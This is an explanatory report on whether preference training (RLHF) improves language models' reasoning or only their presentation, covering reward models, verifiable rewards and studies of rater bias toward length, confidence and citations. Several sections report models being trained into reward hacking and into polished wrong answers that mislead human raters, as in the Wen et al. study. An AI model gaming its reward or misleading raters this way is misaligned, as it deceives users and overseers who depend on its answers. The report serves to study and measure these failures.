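# Does reinforcement learning from human preferences improve a model's reasoning, or only how its answers look?

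## What do the two training methods reward, and how would better reasoning show?

A large language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Base models hold a lot of knowledge but make poor assistants. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two open models continued the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the right name, then ran on into unrelated scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, completed the sentence, added one more, and stopped. Both outputs contained the correct fact but differed in form.

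Developers usually do this further training in stages. They first give the model example answers to imitate. They then train it to favour answers that people prefer. The best-known form of this preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that pass an automatic check, mostly in mathematics and code. Lambert describes preference training as mainly changing a model's style, with a smaller gain in capability. Researchers still dispute how large that gain is and whether the style sometimes hides errors.

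A coat costs 80 dollars after a 20 per cent discount, and a model is asked for the original price. One answer is just "100 dollars", which is correct because 80 divided by 0.8 is 100. A longer answer restates the problem, works out 20 per cent of 80 as 16, adds it back under a neat heading, and confidently gives 96 dollars. This is wrong because the discount was 20 per cent of the original price, not of the sale price. Depending on where the reward comes from, training may reinforce the short answer, which makes correct answers more frequent, or the long one, which teaches the model to sound right.

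### Rewards from human comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the RLHF method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labelers. Then they sampled four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts and had the labelers rank them. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

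These comparisons train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

$r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

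The formula contains no term for truth. It uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma. No score therefore marks an answer as correct, and one wrong answer can score well above another. Correctness affects the reward only to the extent that raters notice it and base their choice on it. Their choices are also noisy, since Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

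In the last step the language model, now called the policy, learns to produce answers with high scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score over prompts and sampled answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy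 could drift towards answers unlike those on which the reward model is accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

They also derive the form of the ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model gives the short correct answer about the coat three times as often as the long wrong one, that $\beta$ is 0.5, and that the reward model scores the long answer one point higher. The odds then shift towards the wrong answer by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4. When the model gives one of these two answers, the chance that it gives the correct one falls from 75% to about 29%.

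Real reward models do not always score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five of them scored a correct solution above an incorrect one on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when the correct solution was either concise or verbose. Four of the five did better when it was concise; one of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time with concise solutions and 56 per cent with verbose ones. The fifth succeeded 84 per cent of the time with verbose solutions and 50 per cent, no better than chance, with concise ones. Verbosity therefore affected the scores, but not in the same direction for every model. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the one-word answer "Rome" scored highest among five answers to a question about the capital of Italy. This is only an illustration, since it involves one easy question and one reward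 model with an unusual training method.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. It trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the starting model's.

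### Rewards from an automatic check

RLVR does away with the comparisons. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL term, and puts a checking program in the place of the reward model:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the extracted answer matches the reference, or the code passes its tests} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a GSM8K problem, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. The short answer about the coat scores 1 and the long one scores 0, regardless of the prose around the number. (*Tulu 3* gives 10 for a correct answer where others give 1.) With the same starting odds and the same $\beta$ as before, the probability of the correct answer now rises from 75 in 100 to about 96 in 100. The optimisation is the same in both cases, and only the scores differ. A reward model that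 scored the short answer one point higher than the long one would have had the same effect as the check.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used rewards of this kind to train R1-Zero straight from a base model. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, where a rule could find it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The model also earned an equally weighted reward for enclosing its reasoning in set tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. This is outcome supervision, or feedback on the final answer only, so a faulty derivation that happens to reach the right number earns the full reward. Process supervision is meant to prevent this by grading each step of a solution.

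DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy gained reward in ways that did not serve the goal. It did use them for general requests when training the later R1 model, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

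RLVR is limited because most requests have no answer key. Labelers in the study by Ouyang and colleagues classed about 57 per cent of the prompts from OpenAI's customers as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18 per cent as classification or question answering. Some form of human judgment is hard to avoid for the open-ended requests.

### True correctness, the rater and the stand-in

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that are often all called "reward". The first is true correctness, which is what developers want. The second is the judgment of a human rater with limited time. The third is a learned or simulated substitute for that rater. The policy trains against this substitute because asking a person to rate every sampled answer would cost too much.

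Their programming experiment shows how much the stand-in's verdicts, the raters' verdicts and true correctness can differ. A program was truly correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, 34 on average. The raters, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, such raters had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the stand-in gave a reward for passing the two easiest unit tests. The stand-in's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, not far below the 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. In this one setting, then, the stand-in approximated the raters fairly well, and the larger gap was between the raters' verdicts and true correctness.

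If the reward model, which stands in for the rater, misjudges what the rater would prefer, training produces text that scores well but that people dislike. Wen and colleagues point out that people who recognise a bad output can reject it. A rater's own mistakes are harder to catch, because the resulting output satisfies the people who would have to notice the error. More comparisons from the same raters under the same time limit can help the reward model predict their preferences, but they don't make the raters' judgments more accurate.

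RLVR removes the rater, but its check is still a stand-in for correctness. The two easiest tests in the programming experiment were also an automatic check, but a weak one. Checkers for mathematical answers make mistakes too. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collected 168 cases in which math-verify, a common rule-based checker, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model about whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent. Human labels matched o3's judgement in 94 per cent of them. These were all disputed cases with complicated answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions, so the figure doesn't estimate the checker's error rate on problems with plain numerical answers.

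### What would count as evidence

Presentation is everything about an answer that can change without affecting whether it is correct, including length, layout, tone, stated confidence and rhetorical force. The measures below reflect presentation and reasoning to different degrees.

| Measure | Definition | What a rise suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning accuracy | Share of answers, or of steps, that are correct by a standard independent of the rater's impression | Better reasoning |
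| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct | Correct answers within reach on more problems |
| Win rate | Share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's answer to a rival's | Better reasoning, better presentation or both |
| Human approval rate | Share of a model's answers that human judges mark as correct | Better presentation, if accuracy stays flat |
| False positive rate | Share of wrong answers that human judges mark as correct | Errors that are harder to spot |
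| Calibration | Agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right | Stated confidence that deserves more trust, at any level of accuracy |

Win rates are the easiest of these measures to over-interpret. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and preference was Ouyang and colleagues' main metric. Either better reasoning or better-looking answers could explain that result. Ouyang and colleagues also found that, on tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 versus 41 per cent). This is closer to a measure of correctness, although labelers made those judgments too.

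A rise in approval without a rise in accuracy is ambiguous. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and judges approve 35 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, or 55 per cent overall. After training it still gets 50 right, but approval rises to 65 per cent. If the ten extra approvals went to right answers, the model has become better at explaining them, which helps its users. If they went to wrong answers, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges approve, has risen from 40 to 60 per cent. Approval and accuracy are the same in both cases, but the false positive rate differs. Wen and colleagues compute it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that they compare the same items.

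The form of an answer can also change accuracy scores. In *SanSi* (2026), training with one of the rewards made a model's short factual answers about twice as long. Exact match with the answer key fell from 32.5 to 9.6 per cent, yet a more lenient grader found about as many answers correct as before (37.5 per cent, against 37.0). Anyone who looked only at exact match would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost much of its knowledge. Scores can also rise without better reasoning, when a model merely learns to put its answer where the checker can find it. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, guard against this by separating wrong reasoning from right reasoning in the wrong format. On a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model, failed 26.6 per cent through wrong reasoning and 1.8 per cent through wrong format, so fixing formats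 alone could have raised its score by less than two points.

It is harder to grade the steps themselves without mixing in other qualities. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores the final answer as 0 or 1 and has a separate judge model grade whether the steps are valid, whether the response checks its answer, whether it is clear, and whether it avoids dead ends. Grading these separately is useful, but the method then takes a plain average of the four grades. A response with invalid steps can therefore score 0.75 out of 1 if it does well on the other three, so only the validity grade, taken by itself, measures whether the reasoning is sound.

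Reasoning and presentation also overlap, because a language model does much of its working in the text it produces. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so the model can use an intermediate result in the next step once it has written it out. A model that first writes "80 is 80 per cent of the old price" is more likely to divide by 0.8 than one that goes straight to a number. Prompting a model to reason step by step can raise its accuracy on complex tasks without further training, an effect that DeepSeek-AI treats as established. During R1-Zero's training, its responses grew steadily longer and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The reward did not directly favour longer responses. Because length and accuracy both changed in the same training run, we cannot tell from these figures how much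 of the gain came from the longer working.

Training a model to suit its readers can also make it less accurate. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when DeepSeek-AI trained R1, it added a reward for staying in one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

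## What do people reward when they compare answers?

Anything that sways people's choices between answers can influence the reward. Several research groups have studied these choices separately from model training. Some change one feature of an answer, such as its tone or length, and record how people's ratings change. Others search large collections of votes for features that winning answers tend to share.

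### Which errors lower a rating

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Other crowdworkers checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including repetition, factual mistakes and refusal of a reasonable request.

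The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt lowered it much less. The regression can't show whether raters missed the factual errors or noticed and forgave them. It may also underestimate how much raters care about facts, because the crowdworkers who labeled the errors could have missed some.

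The raters were at least paying attention. As a check, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that a model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97 per cent of the time. But crowdworkers also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, even though there was no reason to expect more. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and that this affects how they judge each fault.

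### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the answers' tone. They put a hidden instruction before each prompt, telling the model to write assertively, as if it knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two other instructions asked for complex or simple language. Because changing the tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the three researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves and treated their own labels as the expert standard. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

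| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When the model was given no instruction about tone, crowdworkers reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. The proportion fell to about one in eleven for assertive answers and rose to more than half for cautious ones. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the reverse. A model trained on the crowdworkers' error reports would therefore have learned to favor the assertive tone, which had the most mistakes. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers contained fewer mistakes partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

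Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although Hosking and colleagues had expected complex language to make a writer seem knowledgeable and so hide errors.

The researchers' own figures are rough. They had 300 answers across five conditions, or about 60 for each, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent is only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is much too large to explain this way.

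Lack of time probably contributed to it. Crowdworkers were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both answers and check each for seven kinds of error.

Answers rated as more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that people like confidence or that good answers sound confident. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to change their tone, assertive answers scored slightly above the baseline and cautious ones scored worst, which is some evidence that people like confidence. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The researchers call this comparison preliminary because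 the models differed in many other ways.

### Longer answers

An explanation can also persuade by its length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 179 people, who each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." At each length, the model stated high, medium or low certainty. The researchers spread these versions evenly over the questions so that answers with long explanations were not right more often than the others.

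Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was correct, whether it was right or wrong. To see whether people had also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues calculated the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one.

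Most participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they could give their own answer after seeing the model's. When the two differed, the participants were right 33 per cent of the time, and the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Someone who knows the subject might get more out of a long explanation. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were not statistically significantly better at spotting wrong answers, but self-rating is a weak measure of expertise. The experiment also asked people what they believed, not which answer they preferred.

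Evidence about preference comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, this time with one strength score for each model instead of one for each answer. In 2024 LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added the style of the answers to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

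Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. Each $z$ measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length, number of headings, number of bold phrases or number of lists. Each $\gamma$ is the weight voters appear to give that feature. The regression can estimate strengths and style weights together because the same model writes the longer answer in some contests and the shorter in others.

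As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the differences are relative. For length, the calculation is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

which LMSYS then rescales so that the weights of different features are comparable. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

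Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. Lists had 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. If these weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56 per cent of contests between equally strong models. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins just under 51 per cent.

Some models changed rank considerably when LMSYS controlled for the style of their answers. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first, so style did not account for its lead.

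The adjusted ranking still doesn't measure correctness, because nobody checked whether the winning answers were right. The adjustment can also overcorrect. A model that writes out its working may give answers that are both longer and more often correct, and the regression will attribute part of that advantage to length. LMSYS gives this example and proposes randomized trials to resolve the problem.

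Emotional tone seems to matter much less than length. In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone to the regression, using a language model to label each answer's tone. Very positive tone had a small positive weight (0.029) and neutral tone a small negative one (−0.026), while length had a weight of 0.238. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time in the raw votes, but that figure exaggerates the effect of tone because it doesn't account for length or for which models write cheerfully.

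### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation should help a reader check an answer, but it can also just look reassuring. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from a separate section of Chatbot Arena, where the models could search the web, and used the same kind of regression. Users favoured answers with more citations (a weight of 0.209) and longer answers (0.334).

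For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim beside it. The number of citations that supported their claims had a weight of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had almost the same weight, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users apparently rewarded the presence of a source without opening the page to check what it contained.

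Miroyan and colleagues claim only that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits. The "irrelevant" label also covers citations to sources on loosely related topics and citations for claims that go slightly beyond what the source supports, and a reader could reasonably find some of these useful. Still, a reward model trained on such votes seems unlikely to learn to value accurate citation.

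### Preferences when the facts are known

In the experiments described so far, people may have favoured worse answers because they did not notice their faults. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) ruled out that explanation in *Fool Me, Fool Me*. They showed people pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events the model could not know about. In one answer ChatGPT admitted that it might not know, and in the other it gave false information. The instructions described the two answers this way and asked people to pick the one they liked better.

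In one version of the experiment, 80 people made five choices each and chose the falsehood 273 times out of 400 (68 per cent). After each choice, they judged whether a sentence from the chosen answer was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they were wrong. Those who had picked the falsehood judged correctly 85 per cent of the time, so most of them were not deceived. The result was nearly the same in an earlier version without this quiz, where people chose the falsehood 247 times out of 355 (70 per cent).

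The statistical test treats the 400 choices as independent, although 80 people made five each. This overstates the precision of the result, but a 68 per cent majority would be unlikely to arise by chance even with only 80 independent choices.

It is less clear what the majority preferred, because no pair included an answer that was both true and informative. Many participants picked a false answer with some content over an honest answer with none, but this doesn't show that people prefer falsehood to truth. They also had no use for the information, since they were doing a paid task that took about three minutes. In a questionnaire, participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some commented that admitting ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more. The results suggest that raters who recognise a falsehood won't always vote against it, at least when the only alternative is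 "I don't know".

In two further experiments, Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues offered people the same answer with or without markings showing which sentences were true or false. Without a quiz, people chose the unmarked answer 60 per cent of the time and described it as neater. When a different group had to judge a sentence afterwards, choices split almost evenly, 51 to 49. Having to use the information may have made the markings more attractive, although the same quiz barely changed the preference for falsehoods.

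People also do not always like what helps them reach the right answer. In *It Matters How You Say It* (July 2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false. For each claim, participants could ask for advice and then change their answer. The researchers had written the advice in eight styles and presented each style as a different advisor. One advisor simply stated the key evidence, another explained it step by step, and a third asked probing questions.

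People ranked one advisor above each of the others and described it as quick and uncomplicated. This advisor surrounded the key fact with related but distracting details. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, it listed some of the gas's properties and said that the physician Daniel Rutherford called it "noxious air" that year, but didn't say that he discovered it. People's accuracy rose by only about ten percentage points after this advisor's advice, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). The advisor that stated the evidence and the one that explained it step by step both raised accuracy significantly, but they ranked in the middle. Participants learned after every claim whether they had been right, so they had some chance to notice which advice helped.

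This evidence is suggestive at best. Each advisor dealt with its own five claims, so its results depend partly on how easy those claims were to settle. A gain of ten points may also be real even though the study could not confirm it. Sabouri and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. They also found that people's confidence rose after advice from every advisor, including the one that asked probing questions and did not improve their accuracy.

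### When correctness does win votes

People reward correctness when they can see it. The misplaced answers in the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues had an obvious fault, and raters almost always marked them down. The crowdworkers also agreed with one another more about obvious faults. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request but 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. They could recognise a refusal just by reading the answer, but might have to look up a date to know it was wrong.

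The votes in *Search Arena* fit this pattern. When users wanted a specific fact, answer length had a weight of 0.156 in their votes, less than half its weight over all prompts. Miroyan and colleagues also used the ordinary Chatbot Arena to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without. They switched off citations so that users could not favour the searching version for its sources. The two versions were about equal over all prompts, but users preferred the searching version on factual questions, which Miroyan and colleagues attributed to its more precise dates, names and figures. We would expect this preference if users valued correct facts, but precise figures can impress people even when they are wrong, and the study did not check whether the answers were correct.

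There is little evidence on whether expertise helps raters see errors, though it should. The researchers in the tone experiment found far more mistakes than the crowdworkers, but they probably also took more time. In *Search Arena*, three expert annotators re-judged 100 contests. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users' votes 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The votes were therefore not random, but an expert and a user can agree on a wrong answer.

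Even trained people with more time can struggle to tell whether an answer is correct, as the student programmers did in the study by Wen and colleagues. Their task was also much harder than checking a product description, so comparing them with Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers can't separate the effect of time from that of difficulty. To separate the two, an experiment would need similar raters to judge the same answers under different time limits.

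## How much correctness does a learned reward model pass on?

Developers make a reward model by training a language model on people's choices between answers. Its scores reflect correctness partly because of what the language model had already learned and partly because of what the raters noticed. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several language models on the same sets of comparisons. In mathematics, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct did better than those built on Llama and Tulu models ten times its size. Since the comparisons were the same, the advantage must have come from Qwen itself.

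The raters' knowledge matters too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. With guidelines for each prompt, the score rose to 72.1. When the annotators also followed a strict procedure and could use search engines and other language models, the score reached 74.2.

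Reward models also pick up raters' habits. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than", which was seven times as frequent in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Both raters and open reward models favoured text that contained the phrase, although it has no bearing on whether an answer is right. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that such a contrast makes a single answer look better, and that its drawback appears only when a reader meets it repeatedly.

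### A reward for correctness and polish

A small calculation shows what happens when a reward model has learned both. Let the score of an answer be

$$r = a\,C + b\,P$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $P$ is 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one. Take $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these values mean that raters choose the correct one of two equally polished answers 62 per cent of the time, and the polished one of two equally correct answers 73 per cent of the time.

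Because $r$ is a sum, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ by which ideal RLHF training multiplies each answer's probability splits into one part for correctness and one for polish. If the two features are independent in the starting model, training changes the odds of each separately:

$$\text{odds(correct)} \to e^{a/\beta} \times \text{odds(correct)}, \qquad \text{odds(polished)} \to e^{b/\beta} \times \text{odds(polished)}$$

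With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 2.7 and the odds of a polished one by a factor of 7.4. The table starts from a model whose answers are correct 30 per cent of the time and polished 30 per cent of the time. Its last column covers errors that raters cannot detect, where $a = 0$.

| Kind of answer | Before training | After, $a = 0.5$ | After, $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
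| Correct and polished | 9% | 41% | 23% |
| Correct and plain | 21% | 13% | 7% |
| Wrong and polished | 21% | 35% | 53% |
| Wrong and plain | 49% | 11% | 17% |
| **All correct answers** | **30%** | **54%** | **30%** |
| **All polished answers** | **30%** | **76%** | **76%** |

When raters have even a modest preference for correct answers, accuracy rises a good deal. Polished wrong answers also increase, from 21 to 35 per cent of the total, because right and wrong answers alike become more polished. The average score rises by 0.58, with about four fifths of the gain coming from polish. When raters cannot detect the errors, accuracy stays at 30 per cent but the average score still rises by 0.46, so a rising score alone does not show that accuracy has improved.

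The result depends on several assumptions, and the most important is that polish and correctness are independent. Suppose that $a = 0$ and that 40 per cent of polished answers are correct at the start, perhaps because they include written-out working. Rewarding polish alone then raises accuracy from 30 to 37 per cent. If only 20 per cent of polished answers are correct, the same reward lowers accuracy to 23 per cent. So rewarding polish can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the model's polished answers are more or less likely to be correct than its other answers.

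The calculation also assumes that the model is equally likely to answer each question correctly. A model that always answers 30 per cent of questions correctly and never answers the others correctly also has 30 per cent accuracy, but multiplying its odds would not raise that accuracy, because odds of zero stay at zero. Real training also only approximates the ideal policy.

The assumption that the features simply add up is easier to check. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and correctness. They fitted a weight to each quality, like $a$ and $b$ here, and the weighted sums predicted about 82 per cent of the models' overall choices. The weights varied between models, and Gemma-3-27B's was higher for empathy than for correctness. Such models supply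 the labels in some widely used preference datasets, so their weights can be passed on to a reward model just as human habits can.

Cao and colleagues also found that the models disagreed about correctness more than about most qualities. When two models preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate 64 per cent of the time and on which was more harmful 92 per cent. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers similarly agreed less about factual errors than about refusals.

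Long factual answers come close to the case where $a = 0$. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer questions twice, once with a relevant document and once without, and counted the document-based answer as better. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a conventional reward model, picked the document-based answer 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1, asked to judge the pairs, did well on Wikipedia questions (75 per cent) but picked the document-based answer to medical questions only 33 per cent of the time. A score that far below 50 per cent suggests that it favoured some feature of the other answers. But the researchers assumed that the document made an answer better and did not have people check each pair, so some of the labels may be wrong.

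### Tests that set substance against style

Researchers can test a reward model directly by checking whether it scores a right answer above a wrong one. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) generated both answers with GPT-4o, so that a reward model could not succeed just by recognising a stronger model's work. They checked answers to 529 mathematics problems against answer keys and answers to 228 programming problems against unit tests. Other questions covered chat and safety.

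They then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. "Easy" comparisons give the correct answer the more elaborate style, "Normal" ones give both answers the same style, and "Hard" ones give the wrong answer the more elaborate style. In the worked example, the correct answer leads by 1.5 points in an Easy comparison and by 0.5 in a Normal one, but trails by 0.5 in a Hard one. Accuracy below 50 per cent on Hard comparisons therefore means that style usually outweighs correctness when the two conflict.

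In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

An early Skywork model had the best average among nearly 40 reward models. Its accuracy was 89.0 per cent on Easy comparisons, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard. On Hard comparisons it reached only 28.4 per cent in mathematics and 30.7 in code, so it usually rated a longer, better formatted wrong solution above a correct one. By contrast, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a model trained with DPO, did better on Hard comparisons (69.4 per cent) than on Easy ones (57.5).

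Two other benchmarks put more weight on correctness. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024) built *JudgeBench* from difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labeled by objective correctness. In their tests, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

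Scores have risen a lot since then. The Skywork and INF-ORM figures in the table come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who developed the Skywork models. The last two rows come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which has general language models judge answers using written evaluation instructions.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, Hard | RM-Bench, average | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | about 25 | 50 |
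| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | 49.3 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 62.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 54.0 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 86.5 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | – | 91.5 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (2026) | – | 84.2 | 82.9 | 85.2 |

An outside test broadly supports the Skywork figures. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 92.3 per cent on RM-Bench, 87.6 on RewardBench 2 and 76.4 on JudgeBench. A rule based only on length scored slightly below chance on all three, so a preference for long answers cannot explain the high scores.

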